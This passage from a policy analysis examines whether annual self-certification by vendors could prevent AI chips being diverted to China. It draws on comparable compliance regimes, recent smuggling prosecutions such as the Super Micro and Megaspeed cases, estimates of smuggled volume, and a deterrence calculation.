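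The trade figures for 2022 and 2023 can't show whether the clause works, because it did not yet apply. A fair test would compare goods that need the clause with similar goods that don't, before and after March 2024, and check whether shipments moved to countries where the clause isn't required.

### European licences that depend on a company's own controls

Some European export licences depend more on how the exporter runs its business than on what the customer promises. The European Commission's 2019 guidance lists the main parts of an internal compliance programme, which is a company's system for following export law. They include management commitment, staff training, checks on each transaction, internal audits, record-keeping, and physical and information security.

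General export authorisations are Europe's version of the American licence exemption, and most depend on the type of goods and the destination. One in the EU's 2021 regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses lets a company share certain software and technology with its own subsidiaries in countries such as India, Malaysia and Singapore, but only if it also has a compliance programme. Companies normally need a compliance programme to get a "global" licence as well, which can cover many shipments to several customers.

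The closest European equivalent to a validated end user is in a 2009 directive on moving military products between EU countries. A company can apply to its national authority for certification as a reliable recipient. It must name a senior executive who is personally responsible for transfers and exports, and that executive signs a commitment that the company will observe any restrictions on using or re-exporting what it receives. The company also describes its compliance programme. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the authority must check the company at least every three years.

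This scheme has clear advantages over the original VEU programme. Inspectors visit companies in their own country, so they don't need a foreign ministry's permission. Certificates also expire, and naming one executive makes it harder for a large company to claim that nobody knew. But the scheme covers trade among allies with similar laws and working courts, and relatively few companies have sought certification. Its results are a poor guide to what to expect from a new reseller in a country with few export inspectors.

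Like a vendor's internal audit, an audit of a compliance programme mostly shows whether staff followed the procedure, so an exporter could pass even if a buyer abroad had resold the goods. Britain, which has its own system of open general licences, inspects the companies that use them and publishes how many complied. Those results are useful for judging exporters' record-keeping, but a missing form is a very different failure from selling to a customer who supplies a hostile army.

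The European Commission's annual reports on these exports mainly cover the number of licences and refusals and the value of trade. They include no estimate of the share of goods diverted. For most European general licences, then, officials have looked for breaches of procedure, and the amount of diversion is unknown.

### Cargo companies that assess their own security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American customs officials worried that terrorists might hide a weapon in one of the millions of shipping containers that enter the country each year, which were too many to open. In November 2001 they started the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which offers importers and transport companies fewer inspections in return for better security.

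A company assesses its own supply chain, including its fences, staff checks, container seals and foreign suppliers, and sends customs a description. Officials review the description and the company's record, and may then certify it as a member. Later, they visit the company and some of its suppliers to check whether the description is true, which customs calls a "validation".

GAO found in a 2005 audit that companies were getting benefits, which could include fewer container inspections, before anyone had visited to verify their descriptions of themselves. Customs had validated only about a tenth of certified members. It agreed the scope of each visit with the company beforehand and had no written guidance on how much checking was enough.

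Congress responded with a 2006 law that tied larger benefits to validation and told customs to validate new members within a year of certification, where practicable, and to return at least every four years. GAO reported in 2008 that customs had made progress but still had trouble verifying members' security and had no good measure of whether the programme had improved supply chain security. In 2017 GAO found that faulty data had made visits difficult to track. Customs also could not reliably show that members' shipments faced fewer inspections, which was the main reward for joining.

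Most of the audits' findings concern how customs ran the programme. A terrorist attack by container would be so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that the programme works. Smuggled drugs are a better test because officials sometimes find them in members' cargo and can then suspend or remove the company.

Even so, a simple count of seizures would favour members unfairly. Suppose members and non-members each send 100,000 containers, and 100 containers in each group hold drugs. Customs opens 5 percent of the non-members' containers and 1 percent of the members', chosen at random:

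100 × 0.05 = 5 seizures from non-members

100 × 0.01 = 1 seizure from members

The members would appear five times as honest, even though both groups smuggle equally. To compare them properly, customs would have to inspect both at the same rate, or at least divide each group's seizures by its inspections.

When an export programme rewards certified companies with fewer checks, a clean record may mean only that violations went unnoticed. The VEU programme replaced checks on individual licensed shipments with visits that officials could choose not to make. If BIS did this for AI chips, it should keep inspecting a random share of the trusted companies' sites so that it could still detect violations.

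### Defence contractors that graded their own cybersecurity

American defence contractors keep large amounts of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, on their own networks. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contracts have required many of them to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For years, the Pentagon mostly relied on the companies' own assurances. By accepting a contract, a company in effect said it met the requirements or had a plan to do so.

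In a 2019 audit of a small group of contractors, the Pentagon's inspector general found that they had not consistently put the required security measures in place. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password, or enforce strong passwords. Some had failed to fix known weaknesses in their systems. The inspector general also blamed the Pentagon, whose contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before giving it a contract.

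The audit found basic failures in companies that had a contractual duty to avoid them. The audited contractors were not a random sample, so the results can't show what share of the whole industry was failing to comply.

From late 2020, the Pentagon required many contractors to calculate a score and submit it to a government database. A company starts from a perfect score of 110 and loses points for each requirement it hasn't met. Some requirements count for several points, so the lowest possible score is −203. The score made the promise more specific, but the company still usually graded itself.

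MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that cheat the government.

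The company's precise score was easier to prove wrong than a general promise of "adequate security" would have been. But the Pentagon's database had accepted a score of 104 without difficulty. The error came to light because an outsider had examined the company's systems and investigators could obtain the result.

The Pentagon has been moving to outside assessment through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, whose contracting rule took effect on November 10, 2025. In the first year, most companies could still assess themselves. In the second phase, set to begin on November 10, 2026, the Pentagon would generally require an outside assessor's certificate for new contracts involving the more sensitive unclassified information. The rule phases in the remaining requirements until November 2028. Companies that hold only less sensitive information continue to assess themselves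 every year.

An outside certificate lasts three years, and in between a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. This is a sensible use of an annual signature, because the official is confirming that nothing important has changed since the outside inspection, and a later inspection can show whether that was true.

The assessors also need checking, because the contractor chooses and pays its assessor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat once did. In January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising assessment firms, so some firms might have been approved without meeting all the requirements.

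A better score also does not measure how much information thieves have taken. Contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them, but a company with poor monitoring may discover very few. Once outside assessments begin and companies install better monitoring, reported thefts could rise even if actual thefts fall. To find out whether the assessments prevented thefts, the Pentagon would need to search a random sample of networks for intruders before and after they began.

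## Diverted AI chips: what vendors' certificates and checks did

Most public knowledge of chip diversion comes from criminal cases, because nobody has counted the chips in a random sample of the world's data centres. Between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Courts have not yet tested much of what the prosecutors allege.

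### The Super Micro servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The company allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors do not say how much of the $2.5 billion worth reached China in total.

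To get the orders past compliance staff at Super Micro, the vendor, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming the buyer as the end user.

As the buyer's orders grew, the compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space.

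When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of shipments, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers. It allegedly relabelled some of the replicas for a Commerce Department check that December. The Justice Department describes the relabelling only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it may not have fooled the officials.

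An auditor might have exposed the scheme with some simple questions. Suppose each server cost $300,000, somewhat more than the $200,000 worth of H100s in it. Then $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, which would draw about 83 megawatts when running. The auditor could ask for the electricity bills or, if the servers were still in a warehouse, ask why a company had spent so much on machines it wasn't using. The replicas would also have failed an electronic check of serial numbers.

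But better questions may not have been enough, because a board member allegedly wanted the sales to go through and a manager allegedly influenced who did the audit. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly after researchers stopped the factories from choosing them. Super Micro's auditors would have needed similar protection from people inside the company.

The case also complicates the idea of an honest but ignorant vendor. The compliance staff may have believed the buyer's papers, while Liaw allegedly knew they were false. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so Super Micro might struggle to claim ignorance if prosecutors prove the charges. The company isn't a defendant. It describes the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies and controls, and DIGITIMES reported that the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its independent directors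 opened an investigation that also covers its trade compliance programme. Super Micro had an earlier export-control case over Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it does not establish what Liaw did. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang is a fugitive. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

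### Megaspeed and the Japanese buyer

Prosecutors widened the case on December 8, 2026, the day the negotiated defence bill containing the Chip Security Act came out. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that he conspired with Liaw and Chang to send servers to China, including for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers.

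One of Super Micro's checks seems to have worked, at least at first. The company put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If each server held eight chips, the order was for more than 8,000 chips.

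A check of the Japanese company alone could have found nothing wrong. The important question was whether it was buying for someone else, and the one person at Super Micro who allegedly knew the answer was trying to complete the sale. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege Liaw pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns about suspicious purchases to "speed up their compliance review".

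A refused customer can also go to another seller, and a vendor that turns away a suspicious buyer before making any statement about it usually doesn't have to report its suspicions. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about four months after Super Micro's hold. If vendors had to tell BIS when they blocked a customer, BIS could at least warn other sellers.

According to the government, the Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Neither department has published what the agents found, so it is impossible to tell whether the check itself uncovered diversion.

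According to Gulf News, prosecutors allege in the new indictment that Megaspeed presents itself as an honest cloud provider but also helps send Nvidia's technology to China. Megaspeed, which is not one of the three defendants, describes itself as a lawful business and says it is investigating internally. Shao is not in US custody and is believed to be in China.

### What Nvidia says it knew

Nvidia has presented its decision to drop Megaspeed as a voluntary precaution. A spokesperson quoted in *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and that BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

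But Nvidia had other warnings. In May 2025, a month before the block, Commerce investigators asked it for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that American authorities also sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). A careful compliance officer would probably treat such a request as a reason to recheck the customer's orders, though it doesn't prove smuggling, and investigators may not want the vendor to alert the customer by suddenly cutting it off.

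Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had for years said he was certain that the company's chips were not being diverted to China (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, 2026). He made a much narrower claim in a prepared statement for House committees in December 2026, saying he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. A certificate with this wording could be true in a year when smugglers took 100,000 chips, because it depends on what Nvidia believed about its customers and not on where the chips went.

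According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the interview that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Two days after the interview, Huang told senators that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips, and promised to find out whether it had. The House committee's Republican majority said that he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, or why Nvidia stopped selling to the company. A chief executive who had to sign an annual certificate about customers would need this information.

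Jensen Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The indictment does not accuse her of wrongdoing, and the Attorney General has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. But compliance staff can find it awkward to investigate a customer who is close to their boss, even if the boss never interferes.

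The government's handling of the matter is also disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from the department's under secretary. Commerce replied that it acted "strictly by the book".

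### A TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor

In the Huawei case the vendor was a foundry, TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, raised the alarm, rather than the industry's compliance departments or the government. In autumn 2024 it opened a Huawei 910B AI accelerator and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC.

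The silicon allegedly reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as a customer. Sophgo denies any connection and says it gave TSMC evidence of this, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. TSMC says that it has complied with the rules and that it stopped all shipments to Huawei in September 2020.

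If the Reuters account is right, TSMC could have sincerely stated that it was making chips for Sophgo, which placed the order, and still have been wrong about which company would use them. Nothing in the public account suggests that TSMC knew the real user. But it had the design files and the finished silicon, so its engineers could in principle have asked why a designer like Sophgo needed such a chip. BIS later wrote its foundry rule so that a customer's description of its own chip no longer carries much weight.

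The teardown had a great advantage over an audit because it didn't require anyone's cooperation. TechInsights needed only the processor, so Huawei couldn't prepare the site or choose the auditor. But a teardown can happen only after the chips have reached the forbidden user and gone into a product. It also works much better for a custom chip than for an H100, since a genuine H100 in Shenzhen looks the same as one in Kuala Lumpur. To trace the H100, an investigator would need its serial number and a record of its sale.

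TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers its more advanced chips if they could be used for AI. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), carrying a Reuters report from April 2025, put the possible penalty at $1 billion or more. Since the maximum is normally twice the value of the transactions, a fine of that size would require at least $500 million worth of them:

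$1,000,000,000 ÷ 2 = $500,000,000

Fines are often far below the maximum. Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, or about 27 percent of their value. According to Taiwan News, Commerce had taken no formal action against TSMC at the time of the April 2025 report.

### Two smaller prosecutions

A vendor's check may have prevented diversion in a case that led to a second indictment in March 2026. Prosecutors charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The Americans appear to be executives at a computer systems supplier. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had tried several times but "failed to clear our diligence process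 and did not receive GPUs from us."

This is Nvidia's own account, and the last two words leave open whether the group got chips from anyone else. But the check plausibly worked. A vendor's check can be useful without catching everyone, because a group that has to try another supplier loses time and leaves more evidence. Prosecutors can also bring conspiracy charges over an attempt that a vendor stopped, even if no chips arrived.

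The other prosecution began in August 2025, when authorities arrested two Chinese nationals and charged them with illegally shipping millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Chia's *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips*. This case is much smaller than the Super Micro one. Even $10 million would buy only 400 H100s at $25,000 each, while the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks would be about 1,700 servers at the assumed price, with some 13,600 chips.

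### False papers and honest mistakes

| Case | What someone stated | What failed | What worked, and who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers | The buyer was the end user, which prosecutors call false | Holds and at least one audit, which insiders allegedly undermined | Compliance staff became suspicious. Commerce tried to inspect the servers in December 2025 |
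| Servers for Megaspeed | A Japanese company was the buyer, when Liaw allegedly knew it was Megaspeed | A check on the named buyer could not reveal the real one | Super Micro's hold on Megaspeed, and Commerce's monitoring from 2024 |
| TSMC's silicon in Huawei's processor | TSMC took Sophgo to be its customer | TSMC's checks on who would use the chips | TechInsights took the processor apart |
| Attempt through Thailand | The servers were going to a company in Thailand, while prosecutors allege that China was the real destination | Nothing at Nvidia, by its own account | Nvidia's checks on the buyers |

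Counting the August 2025 prosecution, these make five cases. Two, both from the Super Micro prosecution, involve alleged false statements about the buyer. In the TSMC case, the vendor seems to have been honest but did not know who would use its chips. The other two are harder to classify, because a charge of shipping chips illegally, or of planning to, does not by itself show what anyone signed. None of the five is clearly a case in which nobody made any statement.

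A shell company in Malaysia bought 2,400 chips and installed them in a data centre for inspectors to see. If its reseller really was fooled, the reseller would be a second example of an honest but ignorant seller.

The false statements in the Super Micro case were allegedly part of an effort by two of the company's managers to deceive their own colleagues. This is unusual because an export certificate is meant to stop a company from lying to the government. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant in any of the five cases, and the charges against Liaw and Chang are for conspiracy, not for signing a false certificate. Prosecutors may prefer conspiracy charges because they cover the whole scheme and don't depend on the exact wording of a form. Counting criminal charges will therefore tend to understate how often people signed false statements.

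### How many chips reached China

The criminal cases add up to billions of dollars, but they cover only the part of the trade that investigators know about. Several groups have tried to estimate its total size.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. These figures come from a probabilistic model that combines ranges of possible values for each uncertain quantity. Press reports supplied many of the inputs, and the model allowed for the possibility that some reports were wrong.

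CNAS also looked at Chinese online marketplaces. Among sellers who said how much stock they had, the average was about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. These listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers may exaggerate to attract buyers, and several brokers may advertise the same shipment, but a large smuggler with regular customers may never need to advertise.

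According to CNAS, smuggled chips could have made up anywhere from 1 to 30 percent of the computing power for running AI models that China acquired in 2024. Smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end of that range but one of China's main sources of chips at the high end.

The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* put the value of Nvidia chips smuggled to China at more than $1 billion in three months of 2025, after the American government tightened export controls. The newspaper drew on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. It also saw pictures and videos of packaging with the logos of Super Micro, Dell and Asus, and found traders openly advertising B200s, H200s and H100s on Chinese social media. One distributor told the newspaper, "There's no shortage." The server makers said they followed export rules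 strictly and acted against partners who did not, and the newspaper did not suggest they knew about the sales.

At $25,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy 40,000 H100s, or 160,000 a year if the trade continued at the same rate. This is close to CNAS's median for 2024, but that may be partly coincidence. Many of the chips were B200s, which cost more, and smugglers charge extra for the risk, so the $1 billion probably bought fewer chips. The $1 billion figure is based on deals that reporters learned about, and there may have been others.

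The newest broad estimate comes from an April 2026 study by Isabel Juniewicz, part of *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. It puts the number of "H100-equivalents" smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The unit expresses a chip's computing power as a number of H100s; measured by TPP, a B200 would count as about 2.3. The estimate covers several years, so it doesn't contradict CNAS's lower figure for 2024 alone.

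Juniewicz first added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI cautions that the true figure could be higher or lower, because few of the allegations have been proved in court and the total leaves out schemes that remain secret. Her second method multiplies the reported number of sellers by the typical size of their deals. It borrows parts of an earlier CNAS estimate, so if CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, Epoch AI may have repeated the mistake.

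From these figures it is possible to work out how much smuggling might matter. If 300,000 is a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, that supply was about 1,200,000 H100-equivalents. The median estimate would then make smuggled chips about a third of the total:

660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 percent

The low estimate gives about 19 percent and the high estimate about 57 percent. Even the low figure is substantial, though it depends on an estimate of legal supply that is also uncertain.

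A few large schemes may account for much of the total. At the assumed price of $300,000 a server, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 67,000 chips. If all of them went to China, that case would equal more than a fifth of the 300,000 chips alleged by the end of 2025. CNAS published its estimate nine months before the Justice Department announced the case. The discovery of another scheme that size would change any estimate considerably.

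Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on investigators or informants. In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because an exporter has good reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials, while the Chinese importer may be breaking no Chinese law and can declare it.

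Part of the gap may have more innocent explanations. Customs offices often record an import by the country where it was made and an export by its first destination, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. But the method misses smugglers who lie to both customs offices, so it could also understate smuggling.

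Chinese buyers sometimes leave records too. The American research organisation C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips were likely reaching China. One route it identified was direct acquisition by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. Such records can show that a particular institution probably has the chips, which an estimate of the national total can't, and BIS could use the records to trace the chips back to the seller.

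### The schemes that nobody caught

The five cases show how a check can fail, but not how often. Investigators are more likely to find schemes that involve an American company, because they can demand its records and read its employees' messages. The Super Micro indictment depends heavily on text messages, and prosecutors have surveillance footage of two men preparing the replicas. Someone who buys second-hand chips in Malaysia for cash leaves American prosecutors much less evidence.

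This could badly distort any count of false certificates. Suppose there are 100 schemes. In 50, smugglers deceive an American vendor with false papers, and in the other 50 they buy from resellers who ask for none. If investigators uncover ten of the first kind and one of the second, false papers would appear in 91 percent of known cases, although smugglers used them in only half of all schemes. The two alleged false statements among the five cases here therefore do not show how common such statements are.

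Prevention is even harder to see, because a smuggler who gives up after a vendor's questionnaire makes the risk seem too great leaves no shipment to investigate and nobody to charge. The attempt through Thailand became public only because the group allegedly kept trying. Juniewicz's list of allegations also leaves out failed attempts. That is sensible for measuring how many chips China received, but it means the list can't show how many the vendors stopped.

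Vendors' files could fill some of this gap. Nvidia and Super Micro almost certainly know which customers they have refused and why. If BIS collected those names and compared them with later sales, it could find out how many refused buyers gave up and how many came back through a company with a cleaner record, as Megaspeed allegedly did.

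## Does annual certification prevent diversion? The argument step by step

The full case for annual certification rests on five premises:

1. The chips that leak pass through companies that certify.
2. Those companies can find out where the chips go.
3. Having to sign makes them look.
4. Officials find out about false certificates often enough.
5. The penalty outweighs the profit from a forbidden sale.

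The argument does not need all five steps for every vendor. The form might prompt an honest vendor to check for the first time where its chips end up, even if it had no reason to fear inspectors. A dishonest vendor already knows where its chips go, so a certificate can change its behaviour only through the risk of punishment.

### Which leaks pass through a company that certifies

Nearly every controlled chip, including those later diverted, starts with one of a few designers and then goes to a server maker. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia designed those chips, and some company made a first sale that a certificate could have covered.

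But a chip may be diverted long after that sale. A broker who buys retired servers for cash is unlikely to file a form, and no chip moves when a Chinese company rents computing time abroad. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in June 2026 that China could dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). He and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, but a company that depends on Chinese customers would have little reason to do so.

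Congress or BIS could answer much of this objection by requiring operators as well as vendors to certify. BIS's November rule already requires a licence for the larger rentals, and an operator could state each year who uses its chips. That would still not cover the cash broker or the small rentals. Requiring vendors to report on chips they sold in earlier years would also help, because a certificate about this year's sales would not cover a server that left Malaysia two years after delivery.

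### What a vendor can find out

Vendors can learn more about their past sales than they could a few years ago, mainly because of software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects companies could readily supply the information the Commerce Department might request under the Chip Security Act (CBO 2026). This is probably true of sales records but not of the chips' current locations.

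In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex, and that industry and government would have to work together. He has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but Nvidia can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or demand a reseller's bank records.

In its comments on BIS's foundry rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out that a foundry sometimes needs an attestation from the packaging company before it can send that company the chip. The packaging company must then vouch for the finished product before it has received the parts, which the association called impossible to do accurately. The association also asked whether to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory process the chip evenly. If a design is near the limit of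 30 billion transistors, one honest company might count the dummies and refuse to sign while another leaves them out and signs.

Better forms could solve these problems. The packaging company could describe the planned design before shipment and confirm the result afterwards. A vendor could list the chips that responded to a location check and report the rest as "unknown". Some vendors will guess if the form doesn't allow that answer.

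### Whether signing makes anyone look

An executive who has to sign a statement about the company's customers will probably want to read a file on them first. This gives the compliance staff some power over the sales staff, because the compliance staff can refuse to prepare the file until someone answers their questions.

Nvidia has recently given compliance more authority, though no certification rule required it to. According to Huang, it now has a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls, as well as a chief compliance officer. These changes came after press reports about Megaspeed and questions from Congress. Outside pressure can evidently make a company look harder for diversion, but annual certification puts much less pressure on a chief executive than a Senate hearing does.

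A badly worded form could discourage companies from looking for diversion. If an executive certifies something "to the best of my knowledge", every troubling fact they hear makes it harder to sign, so staff may learn not to pass such facts on. Lawmakers have already accused Huang of ignoring warning signs (AP, *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, 2026). Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. The legal definition of "knowledge" covers people who deliberately avoid learning the facts, but prosecutors may struggle to prove that someone did so.

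The form should therefore ask what the company did, as well as what it believes. A vendor might write, "We contacted all 40 customers, 37 replied, and we counted the chips at six sites." An investigator can check each number, and a vendor that had made no such checks would have to report zeros or make a false statement.

### How often anyone would find out

A company that files a false statement can't control who eventually reads it. On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Competitors, reporters and former employees could then read the information and might recognise a mistake that BIS had missed,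 though the release does not mean that the applications were false.

Nobody knows what share of false certificates comes to light, but Epoch AI's figures give a very rough idea of how much smuggling does. Dividing the H100-equivalents in public allegations by the median estimate of the total gives:

300,000 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 45 percent

With the high estimate, the share would be only 19 percent. Newspaper allegations also don't always lead to penalties. If one in four did, which may be an overestimate, the chance of punishment would be about 11 percent under the median estimate. It would probably be lower for small schemes, which attract less attention.

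BIS could raise the chance by re-checking certificates at random, and here an annual duty has a real advantage over a single certificate. Suppose BIS re-checks 10 percent of certificates each year and catches 80 percent of the false ones it examines. A vendor that lies once has an 8 percent chance of getting caught. If it has to repeat the lie every year for five years, the chance is much higher:

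1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34 percent

A front company that closes after its first shipment never has to file the second certificate.

### When the penalty outweighs the profit

Suppose a vendor considers a forbidden sale worth $100 million, with a profit of $50 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale, or $200 million. If the vendor cares only about money and would keep the profit even if BIS caught it, it breaks even at a chance *p* where:

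200 × p = 50

p = 25 percent

The fine deters the vendor only if the chance of getting caught is above 25 percent. If the government also confiscated the profit, the figure would fall to 20 percent.

BIS sometimes imposes the maximum fine. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for shipments worth about $126 million, according to BIS (2026). The company had sent ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a Chinese company on the Entity List. But Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, notes that most BIS settlements are below the maximum, often far below it. Seagate's fine, for example, was about 27 percent of the value of its shipments.

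A fine also deters less when it comes years later. Applied Materials made the shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. For a company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $200 million fine due in four years is equivalent to about $137 million today.

For a large vendor, losing its export privileges would be far worse than the fine. Suppose it makes $5 billion a year in profit from lawful exports, and a denial order would stop them for a year. The table shows how high the chance of getting caught must be before the $50 million sale stops being worthwhile:

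| Seller | Loss if caught | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the maximum fine at once | $200 million | 25% |
| Pays the maximum fine after four years | $137 million in today's money | 37% |
| Pays a fine at Seagate's rate | $27 million | None is high enough |
| Large vendor, fined and always barred from exporting for a year | $5.2 billion | 1% |
| Large vendor, fined and barred in one case out of 20 | $450 million on average | 11% |
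| Shell company with an empty bank account | Almost nothing | None is high enough |

The 1 percent figure is probably unrealistic, because BIS would hesitate to shut down a major American exporter and cut off its honest customers. In the Applied Materials case, BIS imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it for as long as the company complies with the settlement. The suspended order gives Applied Materials a strong reason not to offend again, but it is a weaker deterrent to companies that have never offended, since they can expect a second chance.

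A shell company has no lawful exports to lose, and its owners can empty its bank account before a fine arrives. They may fear prison, if they live where American prosecutors can reach them. They may also fear losing the chips. Suppose they buy chips for $100 million and expect to resell them for $150 million. If the authorities seize the chips first, the owners lose the $100 million, so they break even at a chance of seizure *s* where:

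50 × (1 − s) = 100 × s

s ≈ 33 percent

A quick report that a server is missing could therefore deter a shell company more than a large fine several years later.

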